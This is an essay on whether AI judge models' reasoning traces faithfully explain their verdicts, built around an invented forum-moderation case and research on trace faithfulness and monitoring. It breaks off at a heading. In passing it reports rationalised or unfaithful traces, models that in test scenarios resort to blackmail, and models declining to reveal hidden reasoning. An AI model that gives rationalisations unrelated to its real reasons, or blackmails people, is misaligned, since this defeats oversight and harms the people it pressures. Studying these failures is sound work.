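# Do an AI judge's reasoning traces explain its verdicts? Faithfulness, missing reasons and edge cases

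## Judge models, their verdicts and their reasoning traces

A judge model is a language model used to score, compare or classify text. Its decision, called the verdict, is a number, a preferred answer, or a label such as "violation". Developers use judge models mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. *FairJudge* (2026) names two main uses, evaluating other models and "preference-based alignment". The latter means training a model to give answers people prefer, using the judge's preferences in place of human ones. Websites also use language models to decide whether posts break their rules.

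Most judges write some reasoning along with the verdict, and that reasoning sometimes, but not always, explains the verdict. A moderator who wonders why the judge flagged a post will naturally read the lines above the word "violation" and assume that they give the reasons. To tell when that assumption is right, we need to specify which text the moderator is reading and what it would take for that text to explain the verdict.

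*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave AI judging its usual name and standard form. In the study, GPT-4 graded chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and on conversations from a public voting site. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

### What a judge does

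A judge's simplest task is to score one answer. Zheng and colleagues wrote a prompt for this that has the judge rate the answer from 1 to 10. The judge can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. The two tasks can give conflicting results. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, score answers from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. In 23% of pairs, the comparison did not fit the scores. For example, the judge picked the answer it had scored lower, or picked a winner between two answers with equal scores. Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the coarse scale, since two answers of different quality can both get a 4. An explanation of why an answer got a 4 does not by itself explain why it lost to another.

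Another common task is to apply a written policy. The judge gets a set of rules and a case, and returns a label. Here the verdict is supposed to follow from the wording of the rules, and the wording does seem to matter a good deal. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen 3 models as judges and compared the benefit of reasoning first with the benefit of detailed written criteria. On difficult chat answers the largest of these models was right 79% of the time when it reasoned first and 69% when it had the criteria instead. On safety questions the order was reversed: 88% with reasoning, 95% with criteria. They put this down to safety grading being "policy-driven". (Their judges were still choosing between two answers, so this is only indirect evidence about labelling.)

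An invented case will make the policy task concrete. A discussion forum has two rules. Rule A bans "trading in prescription medicines", and Rule B bans phone numbers in posts. The forum sends every new post to a judge model with a prompt like this one:

> Check the post below against the forum's rules. Rule A: no trading in prescription medicines. Rule B: no phone numbers in posts. First explain step by step how the rules apply. Then give your verdict on a separate line, either "violation" or "no violation".
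>
> Post: "My uncle died last month and left four inhalers he never opened. Free to anybody who needs them. Ring me on 555-0142."

The judge returns:

> The post contains a phone number. Rule B bans phone numbers in posts. The post therefore breaks the forum's rules.
>
> Violation

Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to compare two answers on criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the answers' order and length. The judge is asked for a short explanation, followed by a verdict in a fixed format that a program can extract. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judge models, includes one judge that is asked only for the preferred answer and another that writes its own answer to the question, then analyses both candidates before deciding.

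### Which text is "the judge's reasoning"?

In the forum example, the reasoning comes before the verdict. Text in that position is called a reasoning trace, or trace for short. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything already written, so when the forum judge writes "Violation", its sentences about Rule B are part of its input and could have influenced the verdict. But the word "inhalers" might already have determined the verdict, and the judge might have written whatever reasoning led smoothly to it.

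A forum could also ask for the label first and a justification second. The justification is then a rationale. It cannot have produced the verdict, which was already on the page, though it may still describe accurately what did. (Whether judges reach different verdicts when they must give them first is a question for experiments.)

Current reasoning models write a long working text before they respond, but users of commercial models often can't see it. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withheld this text on the hosted models that their documentation covered. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, states that no setting gives access to the raw reasoning. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but on current models it is hidden by default. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its reasoning models, including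 GPT-6.2 Astra, and supplies summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide to the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes "thought summaries" that users must switch on, but no way to get the thoughts themselves.

Models that people can download and run are the exception. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks those who host its open-weight gpt-oss models to return the raw reasoning by default. The same family includes gpt-oss-safeguard, a model for applying written policies.

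A summary of the judge's reasoning may omit a detail the forum's moderator needs, such as half a sentence in which the judge settled what "trading" means. Anthropic states that its summaries keep the key ideas of the reasoning, and there is no particular reason to doubt this, but such a detail may be too small to count as a key idea. If the summary lacks this detail, the moderator cannot tell whether the judge never considered the question or the summarising model left it out.

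Hidden reasoning also means that a model may write the explanation a prompt asks for after it has already decided. Suppose the forum runs its prompt on Claude Opus 5.5, where users cannot turn thinking off. The model may reach "violation" in its hidden reasoning, then write the requested explanation, followed by the verdict. The explanation is a trace in the sense that it comes before the verdict, but it may have been written to fit a decision already made, as a rationale is. Asking the model to copy out its hidden reasoning may not work, since Anthropic warns that its recent models may refuse such requests.

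### Correct, plausible, faithful, complete

If the moderator does have the judge's own trace, they might want it to have at least four properties. It can have any one of these while lacking another.

A trace is correct if what it states about the case and the rules is true. The forum judge's trace is correct because the post contains a phone number and Rule B bans phone numbers. Anyone can check this by reading the post and the rules, without knowing anything about the judge, so correctness is little evidence of how the judge reached its verdict. A judge that reacts only to the names of medicines, and would have allowed the phone number in a post offering books, could write the same trace. Every sentence in it would still be true, even though the phone number had no effect on the verdict.

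This trace is not faithful. A trace is faithful if its stated reasons played their stated part in producing the verdict. For the judge that reacts to medicines, a faithful trace would read: "The post mentions inhalers. Posts that mention inhalers break the rules. Violation." Nobody would find this persuasive, and it is wrong about the rules, which contain no such ban, but it accurately describes how the judge reached its verdict.

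A trace is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Take "The member is selling prescription inhalers, which Rule A bans. Violation." A moderator in a hurry would probably accept that. It is incorrect, because the member asked for no money. (It could still be faithful, if the judge really did misread the offer as a sale.)

A trace is complete if it states every reason that was sufficient for the verdict and every choice of interpretation that the verdict depended on. For a judge that applies both rules and takes "trading" to cover gifts, a complete trace would be something like: "The post gives a phone number, which Rule B bans. It also offers prescription medicine to strangers. Rule A bans trading, and I count giving away as trading, because the recipient has no prescription either way. Each rule is enough by itself. Violation." A moderator who thinks trading means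 buying and selling may find this strained, so a trace can be complete without being plausible. It can also be complete without being faithful. If this trace also cited the member's rude tone, which played no part in the verdict, it would still be complete, but one of its stated reasons would be false.

If the same judge had written only the short trace about the phone number, it would have been correct, plausible and faithful. The number was enough for a "violation" verdict. But the trace would have been incomplete, and the member who relied on it would delete the number, post again, and get a second "violation".

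So one short trace, citing only Rule B, can come from three quite different judges. Their verdicts on edited versions of the post would tell them apart:

| How the judge decides | Phone number deleted | Inhalers replaced by books, number kept | The trace that cites only Rule B is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies both rules, takes "trading" to mean sale or exchange | no violation | violation | faithful and complete |
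| Applies both rules, takes "trading" to include gifts | violation | violation | faithful but incomplete |
| Reacts to names of medicines | violation | no violation | unfaithful |

To tell an incomplete trace from an unfaithful one, one has to remove the inhalers as well as the phone number. Real judges are messier than these, so their verdicts on edited posts are only evidence of how they decided the original.

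For mathematical solutions, *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) makes a related distinction between whether each step follows from earlier steps and whether the necessary steps are present. It treats both as parts of faithfulness. For verdicts, it seems better to keep completeness separate from faithfulness, because a reason can be genuine without being the only one.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) popularized the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They took the terms from earlier work and argued that researchers kept conflating them. They were writing before models routinely reasoned in text, about explanations such as heat-maps that highlight the words a model supposedly relied on, but their argument also applies to reasoning traces. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, they point out, because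 anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility. Showing that an explanation is useful does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

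Zheng and colleagues print a pair of judgments showing that a plausible explanation can be weak evidence of why a judge reached its verdict. GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred whichever came first, each time calling it more detailed and wider-ranging. It cited advice on dress and language when answer A came first, and advice on titles and eye contact when answer B did. Each explanation is convincing on its own, but neither mentions the order of the answers, which was the only thing that Zheng and colleagues had changed.

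### Edge cases

An edge case is a case that the rules do not clearly settle, or one where several reasons apply at once. A member who asks £20 for a box of antibiotics clearly breaks Rule A, but the inhalers are harder to judge. Trading ordinarily involves an exchange, and a member who gives something away gets nothing in return. However, the forum presumably adopted Rule A to keep prescription medicines away from people without a prescription, and giving an inhaler away defeats that purpose as much as selling one does. Both readings are defensible under the rule's wording.

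If a judge takes the wider reading of "trading", the post is also an edge case in the other sense, because it breaks two rules at once. The phone number alone is enough for a "violation", so a judge can return the correct verdict without discussing what "trading" means. A moderator who reads that trace cannot tell which reading the judge would apply to a gift of medicine offered without a phone number.

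Jacovi and Goldberg thought that explanations probably could not be strictly faithful in every case, and proposed asking how faithful they are for particular tasks and kinds of input. On that view, a judge's traces could be faithful enough to rely on for posts that sell antibiotics but not for posts that give away inhalers. Checking only the easy posts, which will usually be most of them, would not reveal the difference.

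## The claim that a trace explains the verdict

Suppliers of judge models sometimes present the reasoning as an explanation. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight model for applying written policies, together with ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source safety tools. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* says that the model reasons, "so it can explain why" it reached a given moderation decision. This wording treats the ability to explain a decision as a consequence of reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says, a little more cautiously, that developers can review the model's chain of thought, another name for its reasoning trace, to understand how it reaches its decisions. OpenAI recommends the model where "explainable labels" matter more than speed.

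### How gpt-oss-safeguard presents its reasons

gpt-oss-safeguard labels content according to a policy, which developers can rewrite without retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two channels in the model's response. In the reasoning channel, the model works through the policy, "considers edge cases, and explains its logic". In the output channel, it gives its decision in the format the developer requested. OpenAI calls this separation critical for teams that need to audit why the model made a decision.

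Suppose the forum runs its two rules on this model. It could ask for a 0 or 1, or for a label that includes the category of violation. The label has room for only one category, and OpenAI tells policy writers to specify which violation takes priority when there are several. That works if the forum only needs to choose a penalty. But if the forum ranks Rule B above Rule A, the label for the inhaler post will include only Rule B, even if the trace discussed both.

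The fullest format adds a list of rule numbers and a short rationale. For this format, OpenAI advises developers to have the model decide first and then briefly justify the decision. The forum then has a trace, a verdict and a rationale, and the rationale may leave out things that are in the trace. In the guide's example, the list has two rules, but the rationale is one sentence with one reason. The rationale may also be the only explanation that is kept. According to the guide, Osprey, ROOST's system for running moderation rules, logs the policy category and the rationale. The guide does not mention logging the reasoning channel.

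### What OpenAI tested

*Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), OpenAI's report on the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, mostly evaluates whether the labels are right and how the models behave as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against, rather than whether the traces explain the labels. In the test closest to the inhaler case, each model received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if the label for every policy matched the reference label. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool of the same kind.

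The test is strict because the judge must get every label right. With five policies per text and independent errors, a score of 46% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the real per-policy figure could be higher or lower. Still, a judge that often gets at least one label wrong will often have the wrong list of reasons too, whatever its trace looks like.

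None of these tests measures whether the trace explains the verdict. A model could score 100% on all of them even if its traces had nothing to do with its verdicts.

OpenAI did not directly reward or penalise the model for what it wrote in its traces. It warns that they can therefore contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret. For example, the forum might read in a trace that its rules ban all discussion of medicines when they do not.

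This warning is a reason to doubt the traces' correctness more than their faithfulness. If the judge invented that rule and then applied it, the trace would be a useful and accurate record of a bad decision. Leaving the traces alone helps here, because a model that learns to write reasoning that graders like may learn to omit whatever they dislike. OpenAI gives a similar reason for leaving them alone, and cites a position paper it had joined that urges developers to consider how their choices affect the monitoring of reasoning.

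Leaving the traces alone does not make them faithful either. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, its model for this approach, by rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. OpenAI says this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment. That may well be true, but the reward as described was for the judgment, so any reasoning that ended in the right label would have earned it, even if it reached "violation" for the wrong reason.

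OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplied ready-made policies for the model in March, including one on age-restricted goods. Some newer products for similar work give no reasons. In October, OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general availability of a fast service for questions with a limited set of answers. In the example output in Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), the service returns only a probability for a yes-or-no question about a picture.

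*Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes PolicyLM, a small model from the company Musubi that reads a written policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories. It produces no trace that could be mistaken for an explanation, yet the forum might learn more from it in one respect. High scores for both rules would alert the moderator to Rule A, whereas a fluent paragraph about the phone number would not. But the scores would not show how the model had interpreted "trading".

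### The argument in four premises

To get from "the judge wrote some reasoning" to "the reasoning explains the verdict", one needs something like this:

1. The verdict depends on the trace.
2. Nothing that the trace leaves unmentioned moved the verdict.
3. The trace names every reason that was sufficient for the verdict, and every choice of interpretation on which the verdict turned.
4. All of this holds on edge cases as well as easy ones.
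5. Therefore, anyone who reads a trace knows why the judge reached its verdict.

Neither OpenAI nor ROOST sets out the argument this way. OpenAI's announcement can be read as claiming only that reviewing a trace helps a developer understand a judge, which might be true even if traces are wrong fairly often. The user guide makes a stronger claim, that the model can "tell you why it made the decision it made". That claim requires all four premises to be true.

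The verdict depends on the trace if a different trace would have led to a different verdict. Suppose someone replaces the forum judge's trace with one arguing that 555-0142 is an obviously fictional number and that neither rule applies. If the judge still answers "violation", its verdict probably didn't depend much on its own trace. *ConsisGuard* (2026) and similar work on guardrails (models that screen content against a safety policy) propose a related requirement. *ConsisGuard* argues that a guardrail's rationale should be grounded in the policy and that its decision should enforce the rationale. The written rationale and decision can agree even if the decision doesn't depend on the rationale, as with the judge that reacts to names of medicines. Perhaps for this reason, *ConsisGuard* also tries to link deliberation and decision inside the model.

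Even if the verdict does depend on the trace, something unmentioned may have shaped the trace first. When GPT-4 preferred whichever answer about Japanese etiquette came first, it may have based its decision on the merits it listed, but the order of the answers determined which merits those were. When a judge applies a written policy, a likely hidden influence is what the model learned before it saw the policy. *LPG* (2026), another paper on guardrails, reports that models reasoning freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on ideas about safety from their training. Such a judge might flag the inhalers because it learned in training to treat medicines as dangerous, then find a rule to cite.

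The premise about sufficient reasons is needed because a test for hidden influences can miss a reason that the trace leaves out. With the judge that applies both rules and counts gifts as trading, deleting only the inhalers or only the phone number leaves the verdict unchanged. A test that edits one thing at a time will therefore find no hidden influence, and a trace citing only Rule B will pass. The phone number will also appear to have made no difference, which is just as misleading. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two causes are present and each would have been enough without the other.

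This asks no more of a judge model than of a careful court. Courts routinely decide a case on one ground and leave the others alone, but a careful court states that it is doing so, and the losing party then knows that the other questions are open. A trace that ended "I have not considered whether Rule A applies" would still be incomplete, but it would not be misleading.

The premise about edge cases matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. These models are slow and expensive, so OpenAI recommends that Osprey call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous cases and leave the rest to simpler rules. A forum that followed this advice would send its judge mostly posts like the one about inhalers, so evidence from easy posts would be of little use to it. Supporters of AI judges still disagree about how well the judges handle such posts. ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026),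 the announcement of an October workshop, asks what happens when a rule is ambiguous or "when two reasonable people might read the same policy differently".

### What each use needs

A developer debugging a prompt needs the least faithfulness from traces. Suppose the judge allows the sale of a used inhaler, and the reason given in its trace is that Rule A covers only unopened medicines. The developer adds a sentence about opened packets and runs the judge on the post again. If the trace was unfaithful, the verdict stays wrong and the developer has lost a few minutes. For this purpose, traces only need to be right often enough to be worth reading. The verdict doesn't have to depend on the trace, as long as traces tend to mention what did affect the verdict.

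Debugging a policy before launch is harder. OpenAI suggests running a new policy through the model to find overly broad definitions and borderline cases, but this requires traces that are complete on edge cases. If every trace for a post like the uncle's stops at the phone number, the forum will launch Rule A without noticing that "trading" is unclear.

Using traces to audit a judge for bias depends mainly on the traces mentioning everything that influences the verdicts. Suppose an auditor suspects that the judge is harsher on members who write poor English, and reads a thousand traces, none of which mentions anyone's English. This is reassuring only if nothing unmentioned affects the verdicts, which is roughly what the auditor was trying to find out. A trace that did complain about a member's grammar would be much stronger evidence than the thousand that did not. The auditor would do better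 to correct the English in some of the posts, change nothing else, and compare the verdicts.

OpenAI's own check for bias did not rely on traces either. It used BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias, and scored the answers. On the ambiguous questions the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 93% of the time, OpenAI found, and the model it was built from 87%. (These were ordinary questions, not posts to label under a policy.)

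A person who has been refused something needs all four premises. The member with the inhalers wants to know what to change, or whether to appeal. An accurate list of reasons will not help if it omits another reason for the refusal. The member is also unlikely to see the trace. OpenAI reserves the raw reasoning for developers and safety practitioners, according to *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model's page on Hugging Face. The member would get the rationale or a moderator's paraphrase, which can omit reasons that the trace contained.

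### Legal duties to explain

European Union law sometimes requires operators to give people an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For these decisions, Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

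The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. A company that regards the information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

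The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A bank that used a judge model to refuse loans could not meet this requirement with a plausible trace that had no bearing on the refusal, and probably could not meet it by sending the applicant ten pages of raw reasoning. If the bank followed the Court's suggestion, an incomplete trace could lead it to make a false statement, for example that a higher income would have changed the result when the applicant's address would have led to a refusal anyway.

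Removing a post about inhalers is probably not significant enough to fall under Article 22, which the European Commission proposed rewording in November 2025. The forum is more likely to have duties under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Article 17 of that act generally requires a hosting service, even a small one, to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes their post for breaking its terms. The statement must give the facts and circumstances the service relied on, the term it considers broken and why, any use of automated means in the decision, and the ways to contest it. It must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and precise enough for the user to contest the decision effectively.

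Article 17 does not require the forum to use the judge's trace. A moderator could read the post and write the statement. If the forum copies the trace instead, the member will learn only about Rule B. It is unclear whether this is a breach, because the article uses the singular phrase "the contractual ground relied on" and does not expressly require a service to list every ground it could have used. But the member could win an appeal by showing that the number belongs to a public helpline that the forum allows. If the post then stays down because of Rule A, the member will have used the appeal to contest the wrong rule.

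## Whether the verdict depends on the trace

A judge writes its trace before its verdict, so the trace could have caused the verdict, while a rationale written afterward could not. But the trace could also be idle, meaning the judge would have reached the same verdict whatever the trace argued.

Some notation makes this exact. Let x be the prompt, including the rules and the post, r the trace and y the verdict. A judge that reasons first generates the trace and then the verdict:

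P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

The first factor is the probability that the judge writes a particular trace for this post. The second is the probability of a verdict given that trace. For a judge that gives its verdict first, the product is P(y | x) × P(r | x, y), so the verdict's factor, P(y | x), does not contain r. If a trace is idle, the verdict's factor contains r, but replacing r with any other trace does not change the probability.

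"Any other trace" has to include traces that the judge would hardly ever write. For example, two judges might both see the inhaler post. The first answers "violation" 98% of the time after any trace. The second answers "violation" 98% of the time after a trace that cites Rule B and 5% of the time after a trace that finds no breach, but it writes the Rule B trace in 99 cases out of 100. A moderator who ran each judge a thousand times would get about 980 violations from the first and 971 from the second. The moderator could hardly tell from these verdicts that only the second judge's answer depends on its trace.

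### Verdict first or explanation first

In two comparisons, judges showed little sign of doing worse when they had to give the verdict before the justification. One would expect a noticeable drop if the verdict depended mostly on the trace. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave language models 500 factual claims with evidence and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim. Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.5% of the time when it wrote its justification first and 69.7% when it wrote it second, a difference of 14 claims in a single run. Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the verdict first, but Devasier had left its thinking mode on, so it had presumably reasoned before writing either the verdict or the justification.

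*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a judge model to rate short continuations of text. The judge's scores agreed better with human annotations when it gave the score before the explanation. Because the score came first and the study needed only scores, the judge could leave out the explanation, which cut its output from about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 10.

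However, the judge could make errors on different posts under the two orders and still have the same overall accuracy. The position of the explanation would then matter a good deal to the people whose posts were affected.

### Taking the reasoning away

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) argues that moderation judges' verdicts depend little on their reasoning traces. Na supports this by comparing accuracy, resampling traces and examining the judge's internal state.

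To compare accuracy, Na used the training data from GuardReasoner, an existing judge that reasons before it labels. The dataset has 127,465 examples, each with a written trace and correct labels for whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. Na trained one version of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1.24 billion parameters, to write the trace and then the labels, and a second version to write only the labels. Both used the same data and training schedule. Na scored them by F1, which is high only if a judge catches most harmful items and rarely flags harmless ones. The version that wrote traces scored 81.35, compared with 81.42 for the labels-only version. Each score is an average over three training runs that varied by up to about 0.4, so the two are effectively equal.

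On T5-base, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97. Na suspects a weakness in how that kind of model generates text and puts little weight on the result. LeanGuard, the judge that Na recommends, is a classifier with 395 million parameters that writes no text. It scored 82.90, against 82.05 for the published GuardReasoner model with 1.24 billion parameters, and used roughly a hundredth of the computation.

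This is good evidence that a judge does not need a trace to do well on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the judge with a trace ignored it. Two models can get the same score even if only one of them relies on intermediate steps. Na's label-only model had learned to do the task in one step, while the reasoning model had learned to do it in many and might have done badly without them.

Another of Na's results is weak evidence that the verdict depends on the trace. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful items and the reasoning judge caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning judge's confidence scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank items poorly. This clustering would be expected if the judge mostly copied its label from the conclusion of its trace, but a judge that had reached its verdict before writing the trace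 might be just as confident.

In other experiments, removing the reasoning did change the verdicts. When Jayarao and colleagues switched on thinking in their largest Qwen 3 judge, its accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points on both difficult chat answers and reasoning questions. On safety questions it gained less than 4 points, and the next model down gained almost nothing. That fits Na's result reasonably well, since Na also tested safety labelling. Na expects a trace to help where a policy takes several steps to apply or its rules interact. The forum's policy is short, but applying it means deciding what "trading" covers and then checking two rules, which is closer to that description than spotting a request for bomb-making instructions is.

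Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, changed the prompt to remove the explanation. Thirteen judges compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, either writing a detailed explanation before the verdict or giving the verdict alone. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Feng and colleagues counted how often its two verdicts on a pair conflicted.

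On an easy set, with answers from models of very different ability, ten of the thirteen judges contradicted themselves more often when they gave no explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's contradiction rate rose from 22% of pairs to 36%. On a hard set, where one model wrote all the answers, seven judges became less consistent without explanations and six became more consistent, some only barely. Qwen3-30B's contradiction rate rose from 41% to 65%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 47% to 35%.

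Feng and colleagues conclude that on hard comparisons weaker judges need the explanation and some of the strongest do not. This doesn't fit all their numbers, because GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard set, also improved without explanations. But a change in either direction shows that the explanations affected the verdicts. Removing them made Qwen3-30B less consistent and DeepSeek-V3 more consistent. If the explanations had been idle, removing them would have left consistency unchanged.

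The prompt changed along with the explanation, so some of the effect may be due to the prompt change. Also, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro are reasoning models, so they probably kept reasoning in their working text and lost only the explanation that the prompt had asked for.

### Cutting the trace short

A less disruptive test is to stop the trace early and ask the judge for its verdict. If the verdict after a tenth of the trace matches the final one, the judge did not need the rest of the trace to reach it.

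Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, a model from the same family as gpt-oss-safeguard. They also had a second model read the unfinished trace and identify which answer, if any, the trace had reached. On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the interrupted models often gave their final answer from the start, well before the second model could identify it from the trace. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On graduate-level science questions, early answers were much less accurate and improved as the trace went on.

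They measured this by comparing how fast the forced answers and the reader's guesses improved. A difference of zero means that the two improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.334 and 0.185, so the contrast was in the same direction but much weaker.

Neither set of questions involved judging. If judges behave similarly, the verdict is less likely to depend on the trace in the case of someone selling antibiotics than in the case of the uncle's inhalers. Boppana and colleagues also found that changes of mind in a trace, such as backtracking, occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence had also shifted, though not always at the same point. So if a judge starts to treat the gift as harmless in its trace and then reconsiders, its internal confidence probably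 shifted at some point in the response too.

The test can miss the influence of a short trace. If the forum cuts off its judge's trace after "The post contains a phone number", the judge will presumably still answer "violation", because Rule B is in the prompt and the trace has already stated the deciding fact. The remaining sentences were unnecessary, but the first may have determined the verdict.

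### Writing the trace again

Na's second measurement used resampling, in which the judge wrote new traces for the same input and Na took a majority vote of the resulting verdicts. The vote differed from the original verdict on 5.08% of inputs. Na concludes that the judge decides when it first reads the input and then writes a justification.

Na's reasoning starts from the judge's first-glance verdict, the one it would give from the input alone. If the final verdict matches the first-glance verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε, then the trace corrects a mistaken first-glance verdict with a probability of at most ε. Na adds that a trace cannot contain information about the right label that the input lacks, since the judge writes the trace from the input. Na concedes that a trace could still make the label easier to work out, so the argument depends on the size of ε, and Na uses the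 5% as a measure of it.

But resampling does not measure ε, because it only compares verdicts that were all reached after a trace. Suppose a model multiplies 347 by 286 with full working and gets 99,242 every time, so the flip rate under resampling is zero. Without the working, the model might well get the answer wrong. A low flip rate is therefore consistent both with a trace that has no effect on the verdict and with one that reliably leads to the same verdict.

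The judge's traces could also disagree often on some inputs and still produce the 5% figure. If each original verdict came from a single sampled trace, the figure would be the same for a judge whose traces split 60 to 40 on one input in eight and always agreed on the rest. On the split inputs, the verdict would depend heavily on which trace the judge happened to write.

Na does not report which inputs make up the 5%. They may be scattered at random, or they may be mostly edge cases, which would be a much more serious problem for the forum. Suppose 50 posts in every 1,000 are as unclear as the one about inhalers. A 5% flip rate could then mean that the verdict flips on all the unclear posts and none of the others. In that case, a forum that sent its judge only ambiguous posts, as OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard, would see a far higher rate. Na concedes that the benchmarks may be too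 easy for reasoning to help.

Na also defends traces because an operator can read and audit them, even if they do not change the verdict. That is true, but if Na is right about how the judge works, the operator would be auditing a justification that the verdict did not depend on.

Resampling is more informative when applied to parts of a trace. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is a poor guide to what influenced a model, because the model could have written many others. They keep the beginning of a trace and have the model continue it repeatedly. If someone deletes the sentence "Rule B bans phone numbers in posts", the judge may make the same point a line later, so the deletion doesn't show whether that point affected the verdict. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many attempts it takes to remove a sentence's content, and measure its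 effect on the output only once that content is entirely gone. In scenarios where models resort to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation, however striking, had little effect on what the models did.

### Reading the verdict early

For the third measurement, Na used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Na trained the probe at the point where the judge gives its verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the trace. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na takes this to mean that the verdict "is fixed before the chain is written".

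Being able to predict a verdict before the judge writes its trace doesn't show that the judge had already decided. If a forum bans posting phone numbers and a post contains one, anyone who knows the rules can predict from the post that a competent judge will answer "violation". The phone number makes the verdict predictable whether or not the judge uses its trace to reach it.

A probe may also detect something other than the verdict. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with perfect accuracy, but differences in task format accounted for all of that accuracy. A probe on a moderation judge might similarly detect that a text mentions drugs or weapons, which is related to the verdict but distinct from it.

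Alternatively, a probe may pick up the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its internal state just before it first named a wrong one. Their probes could recover the candidate it was about to name 97% of the time, but its final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. So a probe applied just before the judge writes "this could be a violation of Rule A, but" might find "violation" whatever the judge goes on to decide. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on ordinary exam questions, however, the final answer was much easier to recover than the next candidate. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues cannot say what reversed the result.

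*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judge models on comparisons in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 46% of the time. Probes trained on the same judges' activations agreed 85% of the time, and 69% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features. The activations evidently contained information that pointed to the right answer even when the judge chose the wrong one. The paper therefore separates three claims: that information can be decoded from a judge's activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. It establishes the first claim with the probes and the second by editing the activations of 41 judges, but it doesn't make the third. Na's probe supports only the first claim.

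Some early internal states do affect the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes could predict a model's answer before it had written any reasoning, and that pushing the model's internal state along the probe's direction changed the answer. The reasoning that followed sometimes rested on false premises and sometimes failed to support the new answer. When it failed to support the answer, something other than the reasoning must have produced that answer, which comes close to showing that the trace had no effect. Cases where false premises do lead to the new answer are harder to interpret, because the altered state may have changed the answer through the trace.

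### Replacing the trace

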